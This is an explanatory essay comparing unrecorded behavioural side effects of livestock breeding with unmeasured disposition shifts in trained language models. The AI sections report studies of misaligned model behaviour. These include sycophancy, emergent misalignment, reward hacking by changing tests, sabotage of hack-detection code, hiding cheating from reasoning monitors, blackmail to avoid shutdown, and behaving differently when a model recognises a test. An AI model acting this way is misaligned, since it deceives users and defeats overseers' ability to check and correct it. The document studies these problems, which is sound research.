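The committee noted that breeders may spare no expense in caring for elite animals, which could mask the results of selection. One of its examples was a bull that is born by planned caesarean, lives on deep straw and eats a high-quality diet. Such a bull may look excellent but not thrive in ordinary conditions.

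Nucleus housing explains much of why behavior was rarely recorded in laying hens, since a hen that lives alone cannot peck others. It explains less in pigs, because tail biting was visible on the nucleus farm that supplied the Landrace estimate. Breeders could also get around the limits of nucleus housing by testing relatives elsewhere. According to *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens*, the company Lohmann has scored the plumage of its hens' full and half sisters in group cages for more than twenty years, on its own farms and on commercial ones.

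Genomic selection may lead breeders to overlook behavior again, because they can now choose an animal at birth or earlier, long before it could show severe feather pecking or savage a litter. They will detect a tendency toward either behavior only if they have recorded it in older relatives.

### Behavior has no price of its own

Buyers pay for the weight and leanness of pigs and for the number and size of eggs. They don't pay extra for a calm pig, although behavior does affect farmers' costs. *Feeding of Undocked Pigs*, a 2026 review, puts the losses from tail biting at up to €18.96 per pig during fattening. The average loss is much lower. *Influence of group size on performance and tail biting in growing-finishing pigs* (2025) cites an estimate of £3.51 million a year for the British industry, or about 35 pence for each of the roughly ten million pigs it slaughters annually.

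Farmers bear that loss. A breeding company benefits from reducing it only if farmers pay more for pigs that bite less, and farmers can hardly tell which pigs those are, because a draught or a broken feeder may have caused an outbreak. Some of the harm is the pigs' pain, which does not appear in anyone's accounts.

Two cases suggest that the value placed on behavior matters more than the cost of recording it. The first concerns automatic feeders, which record every visit a pig makes and so provide behavioral data almost for free. Kavlak and Uimari analyzed such data from more than 3,000 pigs in 2019 and found heritabilities of 0.17 to 0.47 for feeding behavior. None of the behaviors was genetically correlated with a production trait, and they saw no reason to include them in the genetic evaluation, judging the behaviors only by whether they helped to predict output.

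The second case is the halothane stress gene, which breeders can identify with a DNA test. Gorssen, Winters and colleagues (2024), in *Breeding for resilience in finishing pigs can decrease tail biting*, report that 93 percent of the sires they used from a Belgian Piétrain population carried two copies. The paper does not give the breeders' reasons, but they probably kept the gene for the extra lean meat that comes with it, not because they were unable to detect it.

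Breeders have acted sooner when a side effect cost them money directly. Some poultry companies began selecting for leg health in the 1970s, and around 2000 pig breeders shifted their attention from litter size alone to how many piglets survive. The committee acknowledged that new breeding programs are harder to introduce where the link between welfare and profit is less clear. Even when a breeding goal includes a behavior, the competing emphasis on production traits often dilutes its effect, as *From pixels to breeding values* (2026) notes.

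### Docking, trimming and confinement as masks

Farmers dealt with harmful behavior in cheaper ways than breeding against it. They cut off most of the pigs' tails, trimmed the birds' beaks, or kept the animals in cages or crates. These measures reduced the damage, which left less evidence that behavior had changed.

Farmers have docked pigs' tails for more than 70 years, about as long as breeders have selected pigs intensively. In most countries, researchers have therefore had little chance to see whether wounds on intact tails became more common as pigs became leaner. Routine docking has been illegal in the European Union since 1994, but a survey of 24 European countries in *Feeding of Undocked Pigs* found that an average of 77 percent of pigs had docked tails. The figure was zero in Norway and Sweden, 1.5 percent in Finland and 2.5 percent in Switzerland. Researchers don't know exactly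 how docking works, but if short tails are harder to bite, it may reduce biting as well as wounds.

It is easier to estimate how much beak trimming masks pecking. Janczak and Riber cite experiments in cages in which 40 to 51 percent of hens with intact beaks died, compared with 4 to 8 percent of trimmed hens. Trimming prevented roughly 85 to 90 percent of deaths. If it prevents the same share however much the hens peck, a genetic change that would kill ten more of every hundred intact hens would kill only one or two more of every hundred trimmed hens. A farmer could easily attribute those deaths to disease.

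Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, conclude that beak trimming reduces turkeys' ability to do damage but does not prevent injurious pecking. Single cages and farrowing crates go further by preventing some of the behavior itself.

These measures also weakened the incentive to record behavior, because breeders gain little by reducing damage that a cheap operation already prevents. If this is right, breeders should become more interested when the operation is no longer available, and some evidence suggests they do. The Lohmann article calls the bans on beak treatment a "new driving force" in the search for solutions. In pigs, where many countries have negligible penalties for illegal docking, Rydhmer observes that neither breeding goals nor management seem to change.

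Flocks with intact beaks show the effects of pecking that trimming would otherwise mask, but the results are difficult to interpret. Norway prohibits trimming, and Janczak and Riber report mortality of only 2.26 percent in furnished cages and 3.69 percent in aviaries there. Mortality may be low because modern strains peck less than older ones, perhaps because breeders have selected for survival in groups. Flock size could also explain it, since Norwegian flocks normally have no more than 7,500 hens, while a Dutch producer may have three flocks of 30,000. Separating the two explanations would require keeping old and modern strains with intact beaks in flocks of the same size.

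Breeders probably left fearfulness out of their records because it had no price. Tail docking and beak trimming can hide some behavioral problems, but they do not hide fear, and researchers had simple tests for fear decades ago.

### What people foresaw

Warnings about side effects began early. Some came from theory and others from people who had already seen a change.

| Year | Source | Warning | Basis |
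|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Griffing | Selecting the best individuals can reduce the output of the group | Theory |
| 1975 | Craig and co-workers | Hens selected for early laying are more aggressive | Selected hens |
| 1977 | Goddard and Beilharz | Functions compete for limited resources | Theory |
| 1992 | Grandin | Some lean pigs are hard to handle | Slaughter plants |
| 1995 | Banner Committee | Ordinary breeding can have "highly objectionable side effects" | General judgment |
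| 1996 | Nestor, Noble and co-workers | Turkeys selected for weight are more fearful | Selected and control lines |
| 1998 | Rauw and colleagues | High output puts animals at risk of behavioral and other problems | Review and theory |

The Banner Committee was a British inquiry into the ethics of new breeding technologies. Its remit did not cover ordinary selective breeding, but the committee commented that such breeding was not always neutral for welfare.

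The 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues is the most cited of these warnings. Its abstract lists behavioral problems first, ahead of physiological and immunological ones, but the rest of the paper presents almost no evidence on behavior. The poultry section ends with its only result on temperament, that turkeys selected for weight are more fearful. The pig section covers growth, heat, litters, leg weakness and muscle fibers, but not fear, aggression or tail biting. The conclusions mention side effects on "physiological, immunological and reproduction traits" but not on behavior.

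The choice of species partly explains why behavior rarely appears in the review by Rauw and colleagues. They covered meat poultry, meat pigs and dairy cattle, which excluded the research on aggression in laying hens. Grandin's reports on pigs were available but were weak evidence. The review is better read as a list of what scientists had measured by 1998 than of what selection had changed. Later readers sometimes overstated what it covered. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee credits it with describing over 100 problems, but the abstract refers to over 100 references.

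The theoretical warnings were general. They gave breeders a reason for concern about every unrecorded trait, but nobody could work out which way a trait would change without knowing its genetic correlation with the traits under selection. Most of the warnings that named a behavior came from people who had already observed it in selected animals, after the change had happened.

A general warning can still be useful if it leads someone to check for a wide range of problems. In 2004 the committee's predecessor recommended targeted checks on farms that received new types of breeding animals. These checks don't require anyone to guess the problem in advance. Like the Banner Committee before it, the predecessor also wanted a standing committee to evaluate breeding programs. The government rejected that proposal and asked the existing council for advice instead.

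By 2012 the committee saw evidence linking high output to two specific behaviors, tail biting and injurious pecking, though it called the effect of selection on behavior unclear. For tail biting it cited the Landrace estimate by Breuer and colleagues. For pecking it relied on differences in gene activity between hens that peck a lot and hens that do not, including in some genes involved in muscle development. These differences do not show that selection for egg production increased pecking.

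### How breeders and researchers record behavior now

Most current methods record the results of behavior, not the behavior itself. Technicians score damage to tails, ears, skin and plumage, and estimates from these scores show that pig breeders could reduce tail damage, though only slowly. In turkeys, the location of wounds helps identify the behavior. Head and neck injuries suggest aggression, while back and tail injuries suggest feather pecking.

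In pigs, the position of a wound can help identify the aggressor. Pigs that fight face to face injure each other at the front, whereas a fleeing pig is bitten at the rear. Turner and co-workers found in 2009 that front wounds were genetically correlated with fighting and attacking, and rear wounds with being attacked. A breeder can therefore reduce aggression by selecting against front wounds, without watching any fights. This does not work for tail biting, because the biter usually has no wound.

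#### Resilience from repeated weighing

A resilient animal is hardly affected by a disturbance or recovers from it quickly. Gorssen and co-workers looked for signs of resilience in the weights of 1,919 pigs, weighed about every two weeks. They fitted a smooth growth curve to each pig's weights, subtracted the expected weight from the observed weight at each weighing, and calculated how much these differences varied. They vary more for a pig that loses weight for two weeks and then catches up than for one that grows steadily, even if both pigs reach 120 kg on the same day.

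Depending on the method, these scores had heritabilities of 0.25 to 0.36, which is high enough for effective selection. Their genetic correlations with tail wounds were 0.22 to 0.39, so pigs with genes for uneven growth tended to have more wounds. But the standard errors were 0.25 to 0.36, so the true correlations could be zero, and the paper's title overstates the evidence for this link.

A positive correlation would also be hard to interpret. In one pen, a tail-biting outbreak began when the pigs were about 140 days old. Two pigs lost a lot of weight, while most of the others recovered. A severe bite thus makes growth uneven, so the score partly measures the injury itself. Breeding for steady growth might produce pigs that eat well despite a sore tail, without reducing the number of biters.

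#### Cameras and sensors

Cameras could remove most of the labor if they can tell the animals apart. *From pixels to breeding values* tracked laying hens that wore printed square markers and analyzed the genetics of their movement. *Increased Space Allowance Improves Productivity and Welfare in Growing Pigs* (Hasan, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a housing study, used computer vision to monitor hostile behavior among pigs. A breeder would also need each pig's identity and pedigree.

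Researchers will have to compare the camera's output with pecks, bites or fear responses that people have checked, because more data on movement will not settle what the movement means. Movement in the open-field test was already hard to interpret for the same reason.

Automation has so far tended to begin with physical damage. Most German slaughterhouses that handle turkeys use cameras to score foot sores. In their turkey assessment, Nielsen and colleagues found no comparable system for plumage damage, and only 4 of 17 countries reported assessing turkey plumage at slaughter, even by eye.

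#### Breeders' own programs

Aviagen Turkeys and Hybrid Turkeys each supply about half of the world's turkey breeding stock. The industry lists cannibalism, feather pecking and "behaviour" among the traits in current turkey programs. But according to the turkey assessment by Nielsen and colleagues, breeding companies typically do not disclose how they define, measure or weight these traits, or how the problems have changed after selection.

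The European breeders' association has stated that more than 30 percent of the traits in breeding programs focus on animal welfare. The assessment could not establish whether this referred to turkeys or to all poultry, or which traits it included. The percentage is also a poor measure of priorities, because a program with three welfare traits out of ten could still choose its birds almost entirely on breast meat.

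Companies have a commercial reason to keep the details of their breeding programs secret, since competitors could use them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a pig or poultry breeder records behavior carefully, records it and ignores it, or merely lists it. The details of British sheep and beef programs are public, and the Farm Animal Welfare Committee found much less concern about those programs. The turkey assessment recommends more transparency and using automatic records of individual behavior.

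### What a proxy misses

A proxy trait is useful only to the extent that selecting on it changes the target behavior. A pig may have an undamaged tail because its pen mates do not bite, because it moves away quickly, or because its tail is unattractive to chew. If a breeder selects pigs with undamaged tails, the next generation may be harder to bite but just as inclined to bite others.

Scoring whole families avoids part of this problem. Lohmann gives a family of hens the top score of 9 if its plumage is intact and lower scores for feather loss. If the sisters share a cage, a poor score reflects both how much they peck and how much they attract pecks, so the breeder selects against both.

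The company has also begun to measure beaks. A device records how far a hen's upper beak extends beyond the lower one, on the theory that a hen with a blunt beak will be "less inclined or less successful" in pulling feathers. The heritability of this overhang ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 across eight lines. An advantage is that breeders can measure the selection candidates themselves, even though these hens are housed alone.

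The genetic link between beak length and damage is weak. Across lines, the genetic correlation between beak length and plumage quality ranged from -0.30 to +0.05, and that between beak length and mortality from -0.08 to +0.19, with high standard errors. If beak length and plumage quality both had a heritability of 0.2 and the breeder selected equally strongly on either, the effect on plumage could be calculated with the formula for correlated response. In the most favorable line, selecting for short beaks would improve plumage 30 percent as much as selecting on plumage directly, but in the least favorable line it would make plumage slightly worse.

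Hens with blunt beaks may be less inclined to peck, or they may peck as often but pull out fewer feathers. The researchers compared beaks with feather condition and deaths, neither of which can distinguish between these explanations. If the hens peck as often, beak selection is a hereditary form of beak trimming. It would spare chicks the pain of the operation, but it would also hide a later increase in the urge to peck, because the pecking would do less visible damage. A simple test would be to count the pecks of long-beaked and short-beaked hens from one line.

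Selecting on a proxy for aggression, such as wounds, can have side effects. König von Borstel and co-workers found that pigs with genes for fewer wounds after mixing were more agitated on the scale, so breeding for fewer wounds might make pigs harder to handle. D'Eath and co-workers found that genetically more aggressive pigs were also more active at weighing, which suggests that breeding for fewer wounds might make pigs easier to handle. Breeders who select on wounds should keep recording how the pigs behave during handling.

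### Should breeders fit the animal to its housing?

Some people object to breeding against harmful behavior even if it works. Brunberg and colleagues define abnormal behavior as a sign of an environment the animal cannot cope with. If a pig bites tails because it has nothing to root in, breeding pigs that do not bite removes the sign but leaves the pen bare, and it gives the farmer less reason to provide straw.

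The Farm Animal Welfare Committee raised a related objection to breeding for docility, asking how far breeders may go before they compromise an animal's *telos*, the nature of its species. Farmers want docile pigs, but the committee asked where the limit lies between docility, reduced aggression and a reduced ability to feel pain. It did not claim that breeders had already bred farm animals for reduced sentience.

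The main reply is that animals are suffering now. Bites and pecks are painful, and so is the tail and beak cutting that farmers use to prevent them. Better housing does not always prevent the behavior, and it can be combined with breeding against it. In the Dutch experiment on social breeding values, the benefits of straw and selection were additive. If selection for leanness or eggs did increase biting or pecking, breeding against these behaviors would also partly reverse an earlier change to the animal's nature.

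This reply is convincing for aggression, because a pig that attacks its pen mates less has not obviously lost anything it needs. It is less convincing for blunt beaks, because a hen with a strong urge to peck may be just as frustrated when her beak does little harm. Hens also use their beaks to remove parasites when they preen. Beak-trimmed hens do this less well and carry more parasites, so breeders should check whether naturally blunt beaks have the same effect.

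The hardest case to detect is a pig that does not bite because it has little interest in anything. It would have a perfect tail score and look calm on camera. Before selecting pigs that do not bite, a breeder could give them straw and see whether they still root in it.

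## Unmeasured changes of disposition in trained language models

Like breeders, companies that train large language models can cause changes they do not measure. They adjust a model until it scores well on certain qualities, and its other tendencies may shift too. Users noticed one such shift within days of a release. Researchers found most of the others through experiments designed to look for them.

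### How developers train a model after its first stage

A language model produces text one piece at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests.

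OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of ideal responses, written by people or by other models, and adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals may cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In a simple version, the total reward is a weighted sum:

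R = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ...

Each r is the rating from one signal and each w is the weight that the developer gives it.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change weights that the model uses for everything else. Training a model on medical questions therefore slightly changes the weights it uses to answer questions about taxes. Developers usually want training to carry over, because nobody can write an example for every possible request.

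A model's disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users, across many situations. The term does not imply that the model has or lacks feelings. Researchers measure a disposition by giving the model many prompts, scoring each answer, and reporting the share of answers that show the behavior. The result depends on the prompts, since a model may flatter people who send it a poem but not people who ask about a tax form. A change in disposition goes unmeasured if none of the developer's tests would detect it.

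### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, favoring pleasing users over honesty or good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After complaints about the model's tone, OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company's first explanation was that it had put too much emphasis on short-term user feedback (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

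The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the user-feedback signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall, and training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages flattery, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

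OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it.

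The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard against this fault, because people often like flattery and may give a more sycophantic model better ratings. OpenAI used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The post doesn't report how much sycophancy rose or compare versions trained with and without the new signal. The case is good evidence that a change in disposition can pass a large company's release tests, but weaker evidence about which part of the training caused the change. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioral problems block a release, even when user trials look good.

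### Warmth and accuracy

Experiments can isolate a cause better than a company's review of its own mistake. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the model's reply in each pair rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained each model on this material for two passes, then compared it with its original version on questions with known answers.

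| Questions | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four sets, when the user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| All four sets, when the user stated a false belief | 11.0 |
| All four sets, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models made errors on 4 to 35 percent of the questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, according to the statistical model. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average increase on any of the four tests.

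Standard benchmarks would not have shown the change. The five warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 7.0 points.

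The rewritten replies could still have taught inaccuracy directly, because a rewriter who makes a reply warmer may also soften a correction, even if told to keep the content. A model trained on such replies would then learn to soften corrections. But this is less likely to be the whole explanation, because instructing two of the original models to be warm, without further training, also reduced accuracy, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. Those models had not been trained on the rewritten replies, so they must already have associated warmth with agreement.

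### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if its behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to programming.

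Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated correct and incorrect advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set at a time, then gave each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

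Training on every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained only to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for developers to remove from training data.

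Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a number, so it contains much less information than a written example. They took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to produce, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

Later work suggests that this representation comes from pretraining text, which contains many kinds of character, including villains. A model learns to write as any of them, and fine-tuning on harmful answers may make it more likely to write as a villain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights and identified internal features that fine-tuning had strengthened. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models raised the rate of misaligned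 answers to as much as 62 percent, and weakening the features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

The effect has held up in further experiments, but it is uneven. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice each gave 1,344 answers to prompts from other fields. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 percent for the medical model, 34.5 percent for the financial model and 27.3 percent for the sports model, so most answers were not misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied between questions. They could partly predict how well a model would behave on particular prompts after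 the narrow fine-tuning by using activations recorded before it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt.

The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so these experiments show that training can cause such changes, but not how often it does in practice. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. After the insecure-code training, training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely, so a developer's ordinary later training might remove it before anyone noticed.

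### Cheating on coding rewards

Developers don't deliberately train commercial models to give bad advice, but they may reward bad behavior by accident. They often train a model to program by running its code against tests and rewarding it when the tests pass. The model can pass by solving the problem or by cheating, for example by changing the tests. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. It occurs because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable.

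Learned cheating can carry over from one programming task to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) rewarded small models in a setting where cheating was possible, then gave them harder problems from the programming site LeetCode. The model that cheated most did so in 14 percent of the answers that passed the visible tests, and two others settled at 10 percent. Rates had been higher on an easier set of problems, probably because difficult problems are also harder to cheat on.

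More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat may also misbehave outside programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that this happened in an experiment. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on real training tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also showed more deception, cooperation with malicious people and sabotage in tests. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking 12 percent of the time.

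Ordinary safety training with chat conversations fixed the model's behavior in chats, but some misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated on the tasks, but misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The spread of misbehavior therefore seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the character the model is playing, not just on the act itself.

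Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' main score counts malicious or illegal answers to 44 conversational prompts, so a model that lied about its own work could still score well. Anthropic had also trained its model on documents about cheating beforehand, which may have made the effect stronger than in ordinary training.

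### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. A penalty for cheating can make the reasoning less informative if it also applies to the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied the penalty this way.

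Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

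If those solution features rise in proportion to actual cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The model failed to mention about 11 of the original 100 and about 46 of the later 126, so unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled. Mentioned cheats fell only from about 89 to 80. Cheating-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model still mentioned most of its cheats but used fewer of those words. Anyone relying on a count of the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

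Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model talked about cheating about as much at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop talking about cheating in the first run. It is weaker evidence about why cheating increased, since a model may cheat more as training continues whether or not anyone penalizes its reasoning.

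### Training that improves behavior elsewhere

Side effects can also be good, and developers have begun to produce them deliberately. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to act unethically. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from several companies sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was chats without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

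The researchers tried to correct this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehavior in the tempting scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
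| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about scenarios like those in the test. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

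The methods differed more clearly in a wider automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, whereas training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior on parts of the audit that the training had not targeted. Such training can therefore make a test useless for detecting misbehavior. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training.

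In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Gains of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used only tasks aimed at harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

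Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues found that data after trying many alternatives that worked less well.

If the effects of training are narrow, a harmful change would affect less of a model's behavior, but it would also be harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when it works as an agent, a developer can run thousands of chat tests without seeing the problem. Developers also cannot count on harmful effects staying narrow, because experiments on emergent misalignment show that they can spread widely from very little training.

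### Behavioral tests and their limits

The most direct way to detect a shift is to give the old and new versions of a model the same prompts and compare their answers. This is easy for common behaviors, but rare ones require many more answers. A model that misbehaves once in 100 answers has a 5 percent chance of giving 300 independent answers without misbehaving. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the misbehavior rate from 1 to 2 percent, a developer would need about 2,300 answers from each version.

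It is easy to generate a few thousand answers, but harder to think of the behavior to test and write prompts that resemble the situations in which it occurs. Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest loss of accuracy when users were sad or mistaken, but most factual benchmarks include neither kind of user.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior. When researchers altered its activations to suppress its recognition of tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The rate in ordinary use is uncertain, because altering activations can also affect other behavior. Still, a score of zero is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

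Automated audits, in which one model questions another across many scenarios, cover more situations than a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic, which uses an auditing tool called Petri, cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use. In its study of automated alignment research, Anthropic did not test whether improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A model that passes an audit may therefore need another one after its next round of training, even if that training is unrelated to behavior.

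Reading a model's reasoning is useful as long as it contains what the developer needs to know. Google's accidental penalty removed some of that information. Lindsey worries that this information will also become scarcer as models improve, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

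### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for a shift in the model's activations. In 2025, Chen and co-workers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find the vector for sycophancy, they instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it answer a set of questions, and recorded its average activations. They then did the same with instructions to avoid sycophancy. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

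v = average activation with the trait - average activation without it

To check whether later training has changed the trait, a researcher gives both versions of the model the same neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along that direction:

shift = (average after training - average before training) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, and |v| is the length of the vector. A positive shift means the model has moved toward the trait.

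Chen and co-workers tested the method on two small models with public weights, for a tendency to make up facts, sycophancy, and a trait they called evil. Across many fine-tuned versions, the shift correlated with the change in behavior at 0.76 to 0.97. They could also use the vectors to identify, before training, examples likely to cause a shift.

Persona vectors work only for traits that somebody has named in advance. A vector for sycophancy could probably have detected the change in GPT-4o, but if OpenAI had thought to build one, it could also have written an ordinary sycophancy test. The vectors are more useful where behavioral tests are weak, such as when a tendency has shifted but rarely shows in the model's answers.

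### Comparing a model's internal features before and after training

Wang and colleagues used a method that depends less on guessing the trait. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, each active on only a few kinds of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after it learned to give bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased.

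They took the 1,000 top-ranked features and artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They then identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona." It was active in every misaligned model they examined, and sometimes became more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment. A single prompt could be enough to separate the misaligned models from the others.

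The researchers did not have to name the toxic persona in advance, which is an advantage over persona vectors. But they already knew that their models were misaligned, so they could choose prompts that brought out the misbehavior and keep the features that affected it. A developer checking an ordinary update would have no known fault to guide the search. Any substantial training would change many features, most of them harmlessly, and the developer would have to work out which changes mattered.

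## Whether the livestock record supports the inference to AI

Experiments have shown that training an AI model can change dispositions that nobody measured during training. Most of these experiments used data or rewards chosen to cause problems, so they give little idea of how often ordinary training has the same effect. Pigs and poultry have gone through about seventy years of ordinary commercial selection, and their history might help estimate that frequency if training a model is enough like breeding animals.

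### The argument and who has made it

1. Strong selection on measured traits can change unmeasured ones.
2. In pigs and poultry, some of the traits that changed were dispositions.
3. Breeders did not record these dispositions because watching animals was expensive, buyers did not pay for good behavior, and practices such as beak trimming hid the damage.
4. AI training resembles production selection in the ways that matter.
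5. Developers should therefore expect training to change dispositions they do not measure.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in full. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer come closest in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They quote Darwin's remark that a breeder who augments one feature will "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure," and they argue that reinforcement learning can do the same to a language model. Their main example from breeding is the Russian foxes, which were selected for tameness and also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. The fox breeders selected for disposition and got changes in appearance, which is the reverse of the livestock case. The paper does not cover farm animals or why breeders kept no behavioral records.

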